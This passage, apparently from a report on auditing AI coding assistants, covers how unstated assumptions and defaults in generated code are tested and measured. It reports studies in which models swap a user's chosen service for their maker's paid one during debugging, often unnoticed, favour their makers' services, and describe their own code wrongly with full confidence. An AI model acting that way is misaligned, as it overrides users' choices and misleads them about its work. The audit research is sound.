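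The throwaway programs are needed because a model can name the right choice and still propose an input that doesn't test it. One request was to find the smallest number in a list, which leaves open whether the function may reorder the list. A model might propose calling the function on 3, 1, 2. A version that reorders the list and one that doesn't would both return 1, so the test also has to check whether the list has changed.

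Mitsui tested the process on 40 short programming tasks with Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. Both models found an input that separated the two readings for 37 tasks (92.5%). Some of these inputs were unusable or separated the programs for an unrelated reason. Without them, the success rate was 85% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 90% for GPT-5.5.

Pins guided later code no better than a precise written rule. Mitsui compared three kinds of instruction on 19 cases in which the model would normally have made the opposite choice, and scored the code on inputs that the pin didn't mention. General rules, such as "invalid input must raise an exception", worked in 18 cases and failed in one, where the model had to decide whether lists of different lengths counted as invalid. Pins and written rules that stated their scope, such as "if the lengths differ, raise ValueError", both worked in all 19.

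A pin is useful because it is also a test. In one example, a recorded decision was that a function should accept decimals, so an input of 3.5 should give 29.75. When Mitsui gave the models this rule along with eleven others, both wrote code that rejected 3.5 because they took decimals to be invalid under one of the other rules. Neither model found the conflict in five attempts at comparing the rules as text, but running the recorded input exposed it immediately.

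Such conflicts were rare, partly because the tasks were separate functions with no shared code. Mitsui also didn't test whether a system can recognise that a new request raises a question the user has already answered. Without that ability, the user would have to answer the same question again, even with a large collection of pins.

### Checking the list against the code

A list of assumptions is useful only if the code makes those assumptions. For one program, AssumptionMiner listed the assumption that login tokens expire after an hour, but the code set no expiry. The tool also missed an assumption in the line `users = {}`, which keeps user accounts only in working memory. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues estimated that an agent's explanation of its own work is wrong about 10% of the time, and sounds just as confident as when it is right.

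Explanations of database queries seem more reliable. The models that Xu and colleagues tested almost always described their own queries correctly. But each description covered only one choice in a short query, while a program can contain many choices spread over many lines.

Running the program can settle many of these doubts. As with a pin, the check needs an input for which the assumption and its alternative give different results. To check that the two-numbers function returns positions, one could run it on 1, 2, 4, 7 with a target of 6. Only 2 and 4 add up to 6, so the function will return 1 and 2 if it returns positions, or 2 and 4 if it returns the numbers themselves. To check that tokens expire after an hour, one could create a token, move the program's clock forward two hours and try to use the token.

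Some assumptions don't affect the visible result. A login works the same way with MD5 as with bcrypt, so the check has to inspect the stored hash.

These checks can also be wrong. Mitsui used pins to classify 703 newly written programs, and the results matched the benchmark's own test for 96% to 97% of them. In one task, the recorded result came from a program with an unrelated bug, so the pin rejected ten correct programs. In another, four programs didn't handle negative numbers and crashed on −2, and the pin counted the crashes as deliberate errors.

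The sphere test above has the same weakness, since it accepts any exception. Requiring a ValueError would rule out most accidental crashes, but it would also reject a program that deliberately raises a different error. Checks can also refute only the assumptions on the list, not reveal missing ones.

### The cost in attention

Every item on a list takes time to read. When a model reviewed Mitsui's requests for gaps, only 17.3% of the points it listed concerned the known open choice. Running code helps shorten the list. Among the points for which the model could build two programs that behaved differently, 37% to 40% concerned the known choice. The comparison is rough because the reviews covered only ten of the tasks.

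Wu hasn't tested whether people read and correct AssumptionMiner's cards, and Mitsui didn't measure how much effort it takes to choose between two results. The closest evidence comes from *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (2024), which observed people analysing data with a chatbot. Participants used 36 prompts, about 12% of the total, to correct wrong assumptions, so people do correct assumptions they notice.

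The model's assumptions were hard to notice. An average conversation contained 20 replies, each with about 24 lines of code and 134 words of explanation, for a total of about 480 lines and 2,700 words. Participants lost track of these assumptions and asked for an undo button.

The researchers responded with two designs that let users edit assumptions directly. One starts with the assumptions about the whole task, grouped by data column, then shows a plan and then the code, which gives the user more control over the whole analysis. The other shows only the assumptions for the next step, so there is less to read at a time. Both keep the old version when the user changes an assumption, so the user can easily reverse a bad correction.

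If a tool displays seven assumptions after every request, users may soon pay less attention to them. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without a close look. The sample wasn't representative and the answers were self-reported, but the result fits earlier research, which they cite, showing that people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it.

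A sensible remedy is to rank assumptions by consequence. The rule for deciding when to ask suggests a measure, which is the chance that the user wants something else multiplied by the cost of finding out later. Suppose a model makes three assumptions in a sales report:

| Assumption | Chance it's wrong | Cost if wrong | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunded orders count as sales | 25% | 40 minutes | 10 minutes |
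| Each day ends at midnight in London | 5% | 60 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Dates appear with the day first | 50% | 2 minutes | 1 minute |

If the model ranks its assumptions by how likely each is to be wrong and how much harm the error would do, the one about refunds comes first. Ranking by uncertainty alone would put the date format at the top, although the manager can see it at a glance and fix it in two minutes. The model could state the refund assumption at the top of the report and leave the others in a list that the manager can open.

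AssumptionMiner's colours are a simpler version of this, but they depend on the model's own severity ratings, and Wu didn't test how accurate those are. A good ranking also won't help a user who doesn't understand the assumption. Someone who has never heard of password hashing won't understand "Passwords use MD5", even on a red card. The card could instead say "Anyone who steals the database could quickly guess many of the passwords", which gives that person a reason to change the assumption.

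## Auditing defaults for systematic bias

An audit systematically tests which defaults a model supplies across many instructions. A user can see from a list of assumptions that a program stores its photos with Google Cloud, but it takes an audit to find out whether the model picks Google for almost everyone, or whether a model from another company would have picked something else.

### Defaults, errors and biases

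If a developer asks for code that saves uploaded photos online without naming a storage service, and the model usually picks Google Cloud, then Google Cloud is its default. Switching to Google Cloud in a project that already uses Amazon's storage is an error, because the existing code determines which service to use. A bias is a default that departs from a suitable baseline in a consistent direction. Detecting one requires comparing many programs with that baseline, while a single program can be enough to reveal an error.

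The choice of baseline can change the verdict. Suppose a model picks its maker's cloud in 60% of the runs where the choice is open. With invented figures for the baselines, the comparison could look like this:

| Baseline | Share for this cloud | Excess | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for five providers | 20% | +40 points | The five may not suit the task equally well |
| What experts choose | 50% | +10 | Experts have habits too |
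| What users want | 65% | −5 | Many users have no preference yet |
| What unaffiliated models choose | 45% | +15 | These models may share the same bias |

Unaffiliated models are the best comparison for finding out whether a model favours its maker. Asking what informed users would choose is a better way to judge whether the default serves users well.

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Hand*, studied which services seven models used in their code. In programs for cloud hosting, the models used Amazon more than 30% of the time and Microsoft 2% of the time. A report cited in the paper put the two companies' shares of the cloud market at 32% and 23%. The models therefore used Amazon about as often as its market share would predict, and Microsoft far less often.

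Their main measure, the Gini index, has equal shares as its baseline. If *n* providers appear *x*₁ ≤ … ≤ *xₙ* times, the index is

Σ (2*i* − *n* − 1)*xᵢ* / (*n* Σ *xᵢ*).

If 20 programs are split evenly among five providers, the score is 0. If 16 are for one provider and each of the other four providers has one, the score is 0.6. The median in the study was 0.80, which is very uneven, but a model that matched the cloud market exactly would also score above 0.

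### How to run an audit

An audit of this kind has seven steps:

1. Select choices that are really open.
2. Write an open version of each request, plus a specific version for each option. The specific versions show whether the model can carry out every option, as in Xu and colleagues' database tests.
3. Run each request several times in fresh sessions, with the settings that users have.
4. Score the results by running the code where possible. Otherwise, search the code for the names of libraries and services, and have people check a sample.
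5. Give the same requests to control models.
6. Report the difference with an interval.
7. Repeat the audit after every model update.

The first step in auditing a model's defaults is to write a prompt that leaves the choice open, and it is easy to get wrong. Chen, Tang and Storer (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models*, had models write functions for decisions such as assessing credit risk. One version of the prompt told the model to use every attribute in the data, including age and sex. If the model does so, it is following an instruction, so its code is little evidence of its defaults. Another version left the choice of attributes to the model.

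The same change in settings can raise measured bias in one model and lower it in another. In *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code*, Rabbi, Ling and colleagues (2026) measured how often generated programs treated people differently because of traits such as race or age. When they lowered the temperature from 1.0 to 0.2, the rate rose from 28.5% to 65.2% for Meta's CodeLlama but fell from 40.1% to 19.4% for Google's codechat-bison.

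The last step is necessary because an update can reverse a default as well as lower accuracy on unstated requirements. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, asked three Claude models to recommend tools for sample projects. For database access in a JavaScript project, Sonnet 4.5 picked Prisma 79% of the time and Opus 4.5 picked it 40% of the time. Opus 4.6 always chose Drizzle, a newer alternative. Each model gave only about 15 answers, but a change this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

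### How many runs and scenarios

Suppose a model picks its maker's cloud in 60% of runs and the controls pick it in 45%, an excess of 15 percentage points. If the model and the controls each have *n* independent runs, the 95% interval is roughly

15 ± 196 × √[(0.60 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.55) / *n*].

With 100 runs each, the margin is 13.7 points, so the true excess could plausibly be from 1.3 to 28.7 points. Quadrupling the runs to 400 each halves the margin to 6.8 points.

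This formula is too optimistic if many of the runs repeat the same few scenarios. A model might favour its maker's cloud for speech recognition but not for storage, and running the speech request another hundred times won't reveal that. Let τ be the standard deviation of the true excess between scenarios, and *v* the variance between runs within a scenario, for the model and the controls together. With *S* scenarios and *R* runs of each, the margin is

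1.96 × √(τ²/*S* + *v*/(*SR*)).

More runs reduce only the second term. If τ is 0.2 and *v* is 0.4, the same 400 runs can give very different margins:

| Scenarios | Runs of each | Margin | 95% interval for the excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 18.6 points | −3.6 to 33.6 |
| 20 | 20 | 10.7 | 4.3 to 25.7 |
| 80 | 5 | 7.6 | 7.4 to 22.6 |

With five scenarios, the audit can't rule out an excess of zero. The true interval would be even wider, because the formula works poorly with so few scenarios. With 20 scenarios, the margin can't fall below 8.8 points, no matter how many times the auditor runs each one.

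### Do models favour their makers' services?

*Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) presents VIBench, the most thorough audit of this question. VIBench has 20 scenarios, such as transcribing speech, storing passwords and passing messages between programs, and several companies offer a suitable service for each. The audit covered ten models from companies with a stake in one of these services, along with three controls: DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 3 and Grok-4.1 Fast.

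In direct generation, a model wrote one piece of code from a description, a partly written program, or a description with a list of possible services. In the agent workflow, it built a ten-file project. Four files matched the direct tasks, two were helpers, and four did unrelated jobs such as translation. Each model answered every request five times.

The table shows how much more often each model used its own company's services than the controls did, in percentage points:

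| Model | Company | Direct | Agent workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | +18.8 | +39.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | −4.5 | +16.3 |
| Nova Pro | Amazon | +12.2 | +30.8 |
| Nova-2 Lite | Amazon | −13.8 | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | OpenAI | +7.9 | +18.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | +0.5 | +6.9 |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | Alibaba | +3.1 | not tested |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Alibaba | 0.0 | +3.3 |
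| Granite 4.0 H Small | IBM | +2.9 | +2.4 |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | IBM | +2.6 | not tested |

The excess was statistically significant for six of the ten models in direct generation and for all seven that ran as agents. The confidence intervals come from resampling prompts or runs, not scenarios, so they may be too narrow to predict results for other kinds of service.

They also take the three controls as given, although the excess depends on which models serve as controls. Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google in 47.0% of its direct programs, while the controls ranged from 18.9% for Grok to 33.7% for Mistral. The excess would be 28 points with Grok as the only control and 13 with Mistral. Nova-2 Lite and Granite 4.0 H Small, whose makers sell rival clouds, used Google nearly as often as Gemini did, in 44.7% and 41.7% of programs respectively. Gemini's direct result is therefore weaker evidence that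 it favours its maker than the excess of +18.8 points suggests.

The agent result is much stronger. Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google for 71.4% of the matching files, while no other company's model used it for more than 41.8%. When Catal and colleagues repeated the test with different agent software, Gemini's excess was still 37.2 points. The small effects were less stable, and Granite's fell to 0.2 and Qwen's to −0.9.

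Listing the alternatives didn't reliably help. It changed Gemini 2.5 Flash's direct excess from +30.9 to −3.5 but made no difference when the model worked as an agent. For Nova Pro, it raised the direct excess from 4.9 to 16.8 but cut the agent excess from 51.0 to 10.6.

The order of the list mattered about as much as who made the model. In a separate test, four models acting as agents used their own company's service 67.3% of the time when it was listed first and 30.2% when it was listed last. An auditor who always listed the services alphabetically could mistake the effect of order for a preference for Amazon. The main VIBench test avoided the problem by shuffling the order.

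Catal and colleagues also examined whether an early choice carried over to the four unrelated files. Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google in the first file in 75.6% of runs, and in those runs Google's share of the unrelated files was 90.3%. For GPT-5.4 Mini, the share was 79.3%. Without a comparison to runs that started with another provider, these figures don't show how much the first choice influenced the later ones. A model that uses Google for almost everything would score highly whatever it put in the first file. Staying with one provider can be sensible, since the developer then has only one account to manage, but a developer who didn't choose the first service may end up depending on its provider throughout the project.

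### Affiliation and other explanations

Even deciding which company a model belongs to can be difficult. VIBench counted Microsoft's services as OpenAI's own because of the two companies' partnership. The companies amended that partnership during the study. A model maker with investments from two cloud companies would also be hard to place in any group.

*What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (2026), by the commercial research firm Amplifying, found that OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code each chose a tool its developer had bought more often than the other assistant did. Codex recommended Statsig, a product-testing service that OpenAI had bought, in 27% of its answers about that kind of tool, and Claude Code never did. Claude Code picked Bun, a tool for running JavaScript that Anthropic had bought, in 63% of its answers, compared with 13% for Codex.

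The Bun figures come from only 30 answers per agent, so the 50-point gap has a margin of error of about 21 points even if the answers were independent. The test also had no unaffiliated agent as a control, so the gap could mean that one agent favours its maker's tool, that its rival avoids it, or both. If the company bought the tool because its developers already used it, the preference could also predate the purchase.

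VIBench's results may have other explanations too. A company's training data may contain unusually good examples of its own services, or its service may suit the task better. Similarly, models acting as judges often seem to prefer their own answers, but *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) cites a study in which about half of that preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for the quality of the judge.

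The VIBench results don't look like the product of a uniform company policy, since one Google model and one Amazon model used their makers' services less than the controls did in direct generation. Catal and colleagues warn against treating the results as evidence of intent. Whatever the cause, a developer who wanted a different provider faces the same practical problem.

### Replacing a service the user had chosen

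Zhang and colleagues' study of service providers began after one of the researchers asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to debug a program that used Dragonfly, a free speech-recognition tool. The model rewrote the program to use Google Speech Recognition, a paid service. GPT-3.5, given the same request, fixed the bug and kept Dragonfly.

When asked to debug, translate, extend, test or tidy up programs, the models replaced the service a program used in 11,582 of 571,057 responses, or 2.0%. The rate ranged from 1.4% for DeepSeek-V2.5 and Llama 3.1 to 3.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models removed Microsoft's services most often, and Google's were the most common replacements.

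Many of the replacements happened during translation from Python to Java, and some of those may have been necessary because a service may not support both languages. Replacing a working service during debugging is harder to justify. The rate was low, but in a small human study 87% of participants didn't notice the replacement and accepted the code.

On a set of prompts that included many known to make models replace the service a user had named, the average replacement rate was 29.9%. Telling the models to keep the named service reduced the rate to 10.0%, while asking for a fair and objective answer raised it to 43.6%. These models date from 2024, so the rates are probably out of date, but the instruction to keep the service adds only a sentence to the prompt.

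### Languages and libraries

Models have strong preferences even where no company stands to gain. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on tasks that didn't name a library, and compared their code with an expert baseline, the benchmark's reference solutions. NumPy, a library for numerical work, appeared in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution didn't use it.

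The 192 answers aren't necessarily wrong, since a task can have several good solutions. The main prompt also told the models to use an external library, though other versions of the prompt gave similar results. The clearest drawback is an extra dependency that someone has to install and update.

The researchers also described five projects for which Python is a poor fit, such as a trading platform that must respond very quickly. Each of the eight models wrote initial code for each project 100 times. Python was the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project, and no model ever used Rust, a fast language designed to prevent memory errors. Python could be a reasonable choice for a quick prototype, but the project descriptions made speed or control over the machine important, so defaulting to Python looks more like a bias than defaulting to NumPy does.

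### How generated code treats people

When a program makes decisions about people, the usual baseline is equal treatment. Two people who differ only in a protected attribute, such as race or gender, should get the same result. Rabbi and colleagues tested this on 343 tasks, including ones about university admission, jobs and social benefits. In one, a model had to write a function that decides whether a person is suitable to be a journalist, using fields for the person's degree subject, communication skills, gender and religion. An example of a biased answer is

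```python
if self.gender != 'transgender' and self.major == 'journalism':
    return True
return False
```

One test for bias in a generated function creates people who differ only in gender and checks whether the function treats them alike. At the default temperature, the share of programs that failed a test of this kind for at least one attribute ranged from 28.3% for CodeLlama to 60.6% for GPT-3.5. When programs used race, those from GPT-3.5 tended to favour Black people, those from codechat-bison white people, and those from CodeLlama Asian people.

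The four models in this study are old, and the prompts listed the protected attributes next to the relevant ones. A developer whose data has no field for religion won't get a program that uses it, so the failure rate in everyday code is probably lower.

The rate of biased programs also depends on how a study defines bias. Rabbi and colleagues count a program as biased if it gives different results for people who differ only in an attribute such as age. Chen and colleagues count it as biased only if changing the attribute alters the decision for at least 10% of the people in a dataset. A lending function that rejects older applicants only for very large loans might affect 4% of people. It would pass the second test but fail the first if the test cases included such a loan.

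Equal treatment isn't always the right baseline. Some medical treatments depend on a patient's sex, and a benefit for unemployed people has to take employment into account. An auditor therefore has to decide which attributes are relevant to each task before looking at the code.

The evidence on whether reasoning reduces bias is mixed. *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine small open models on writing functions for hiring, college admission and medical treatment. Reasoning before writing the code lowered the average bias rate from 64% to 40%, but it also lowered the average code quality score from 0.72 to 0.59. Rabbi and colleagues found nearly the opposite for two of their four models. When they told GPT-3.5 to think step by step and "ensure fairness", its bias rate rose from 60.6% to 72.7%.

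The studies used different models and tests, so their results may not conflict. If they do, one possible explanation is that Sun and colleagues' prompts didn't mention fairness. Mentioning it may draw a model's attention to attributes it would otherwise have ignored. Either way, a developer who adds an instruction about fairness should rerun the audit to check the instruction's effect.

Audits can also cover the user's identity. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) examines whether a model writes different code depending on the developer's demographics, even when the task is purely technical.

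An auditor can test cultural defaults, such as units, date formats and names, in the same way. For example, the open request could be for a sign-up form, with no country mentioned, and the specific versions could each name a country. The auditor would then count how many forms require both a first name and a surname, a requirement that would shut out people with only one name. A suitable baseline is the range of people who will use the form, rather than an equal share for every naming convention.

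### Do different models share the same defaults?

Different language models often share the same defaults for common technical choices. All eight models that Twist and colleagues tested had the same three most-used libraries, and each used only 32 to 39 different libraries over hundreds of tasks. When asked for a program to collect data from websites, every model used the same two libraries in all 100 of its answers.

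Newer coding agents agree less. Codex and Claude Code had the same most common recommendation in seven of the 12 categories Amplifying tested. In six of those seven, it was to build the feature from scratch instead of using an existing tool, and the two agents may still write quite different code when they do this. Models from the same company agreed more often. Ong and Vikati found that three Claude models shared a top choice in 18 of 20 categories when they compared projects of the same type.

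Comparing a model with control models can miss a biased default that they all share. If every model uses Google's speech recognition too often, a Google model that does so at the same rate will have an excess of zero. Comparing its choices with those of experts or informed users could still expose the problem. Switching to another model may not help if it has the same default. Where models differ, as in the direction of racial bias, an average across them can hide biases that cancel out.

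### Inferring what a model was trained to prefer

An auditor with access to a model's training can look for the objectives behind its behaviour. Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, describe a method called Obj-Disco. It needs copies of the model saved at several points during training, along with the reward for each answer, and it builds a list of objectives in plain English:

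1. It finds prompts where the objectives found so far do a poor job of predicting the reward.
2. A second model reads how the answers to those prompts changed during training and proposes new objectives, such as "gives shorter answers".
3. The method selects the proposal that most reduces the prediction error.
4. It keeps that objective only if several judge models score answers on it consistently with its description and the scores follow a predictable trend during training.

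Suppose the true reward is 0.7 × brevity + 0.3 × agreement with the user. Once the method has identified brevity, the largest remaining errors will be among answers that are equally short but differ in whether they agree with the user. Those answers point to the second objective, which the developer may not have known about.

In experiments with popular open reward models, the method captured more than 90% of the reward's behaviour. In a case study on safety training, it showed that the model was becoming more permissive about discussing illegal acts. But the method explains only what this stage of training rewarded, so it could miss a preference for a library that the model learned earlier and the reward never affected.

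Outsiders rarely have access to saved copies of a commercial model or to its reward scores, but they can change one feature of a request at a time and see whether the model's choice changes. For instance, an auditor could write descriptions of two storage services, label one as Google's and the other as Amazon's, and swap the labels in half of the runs. If the choice follows the label, the company's name is affecting it. The test wouldn't show whether the cause was the training data or a deliberate decision by the developer.

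Asking a model what it would choose is a poor substitute for such a test. Twist and colleagues asked each model to rank the best languages for the projects that were ill-suited to Python. The model's top recommendation matched the language it used most in only seven of the 40 cases.
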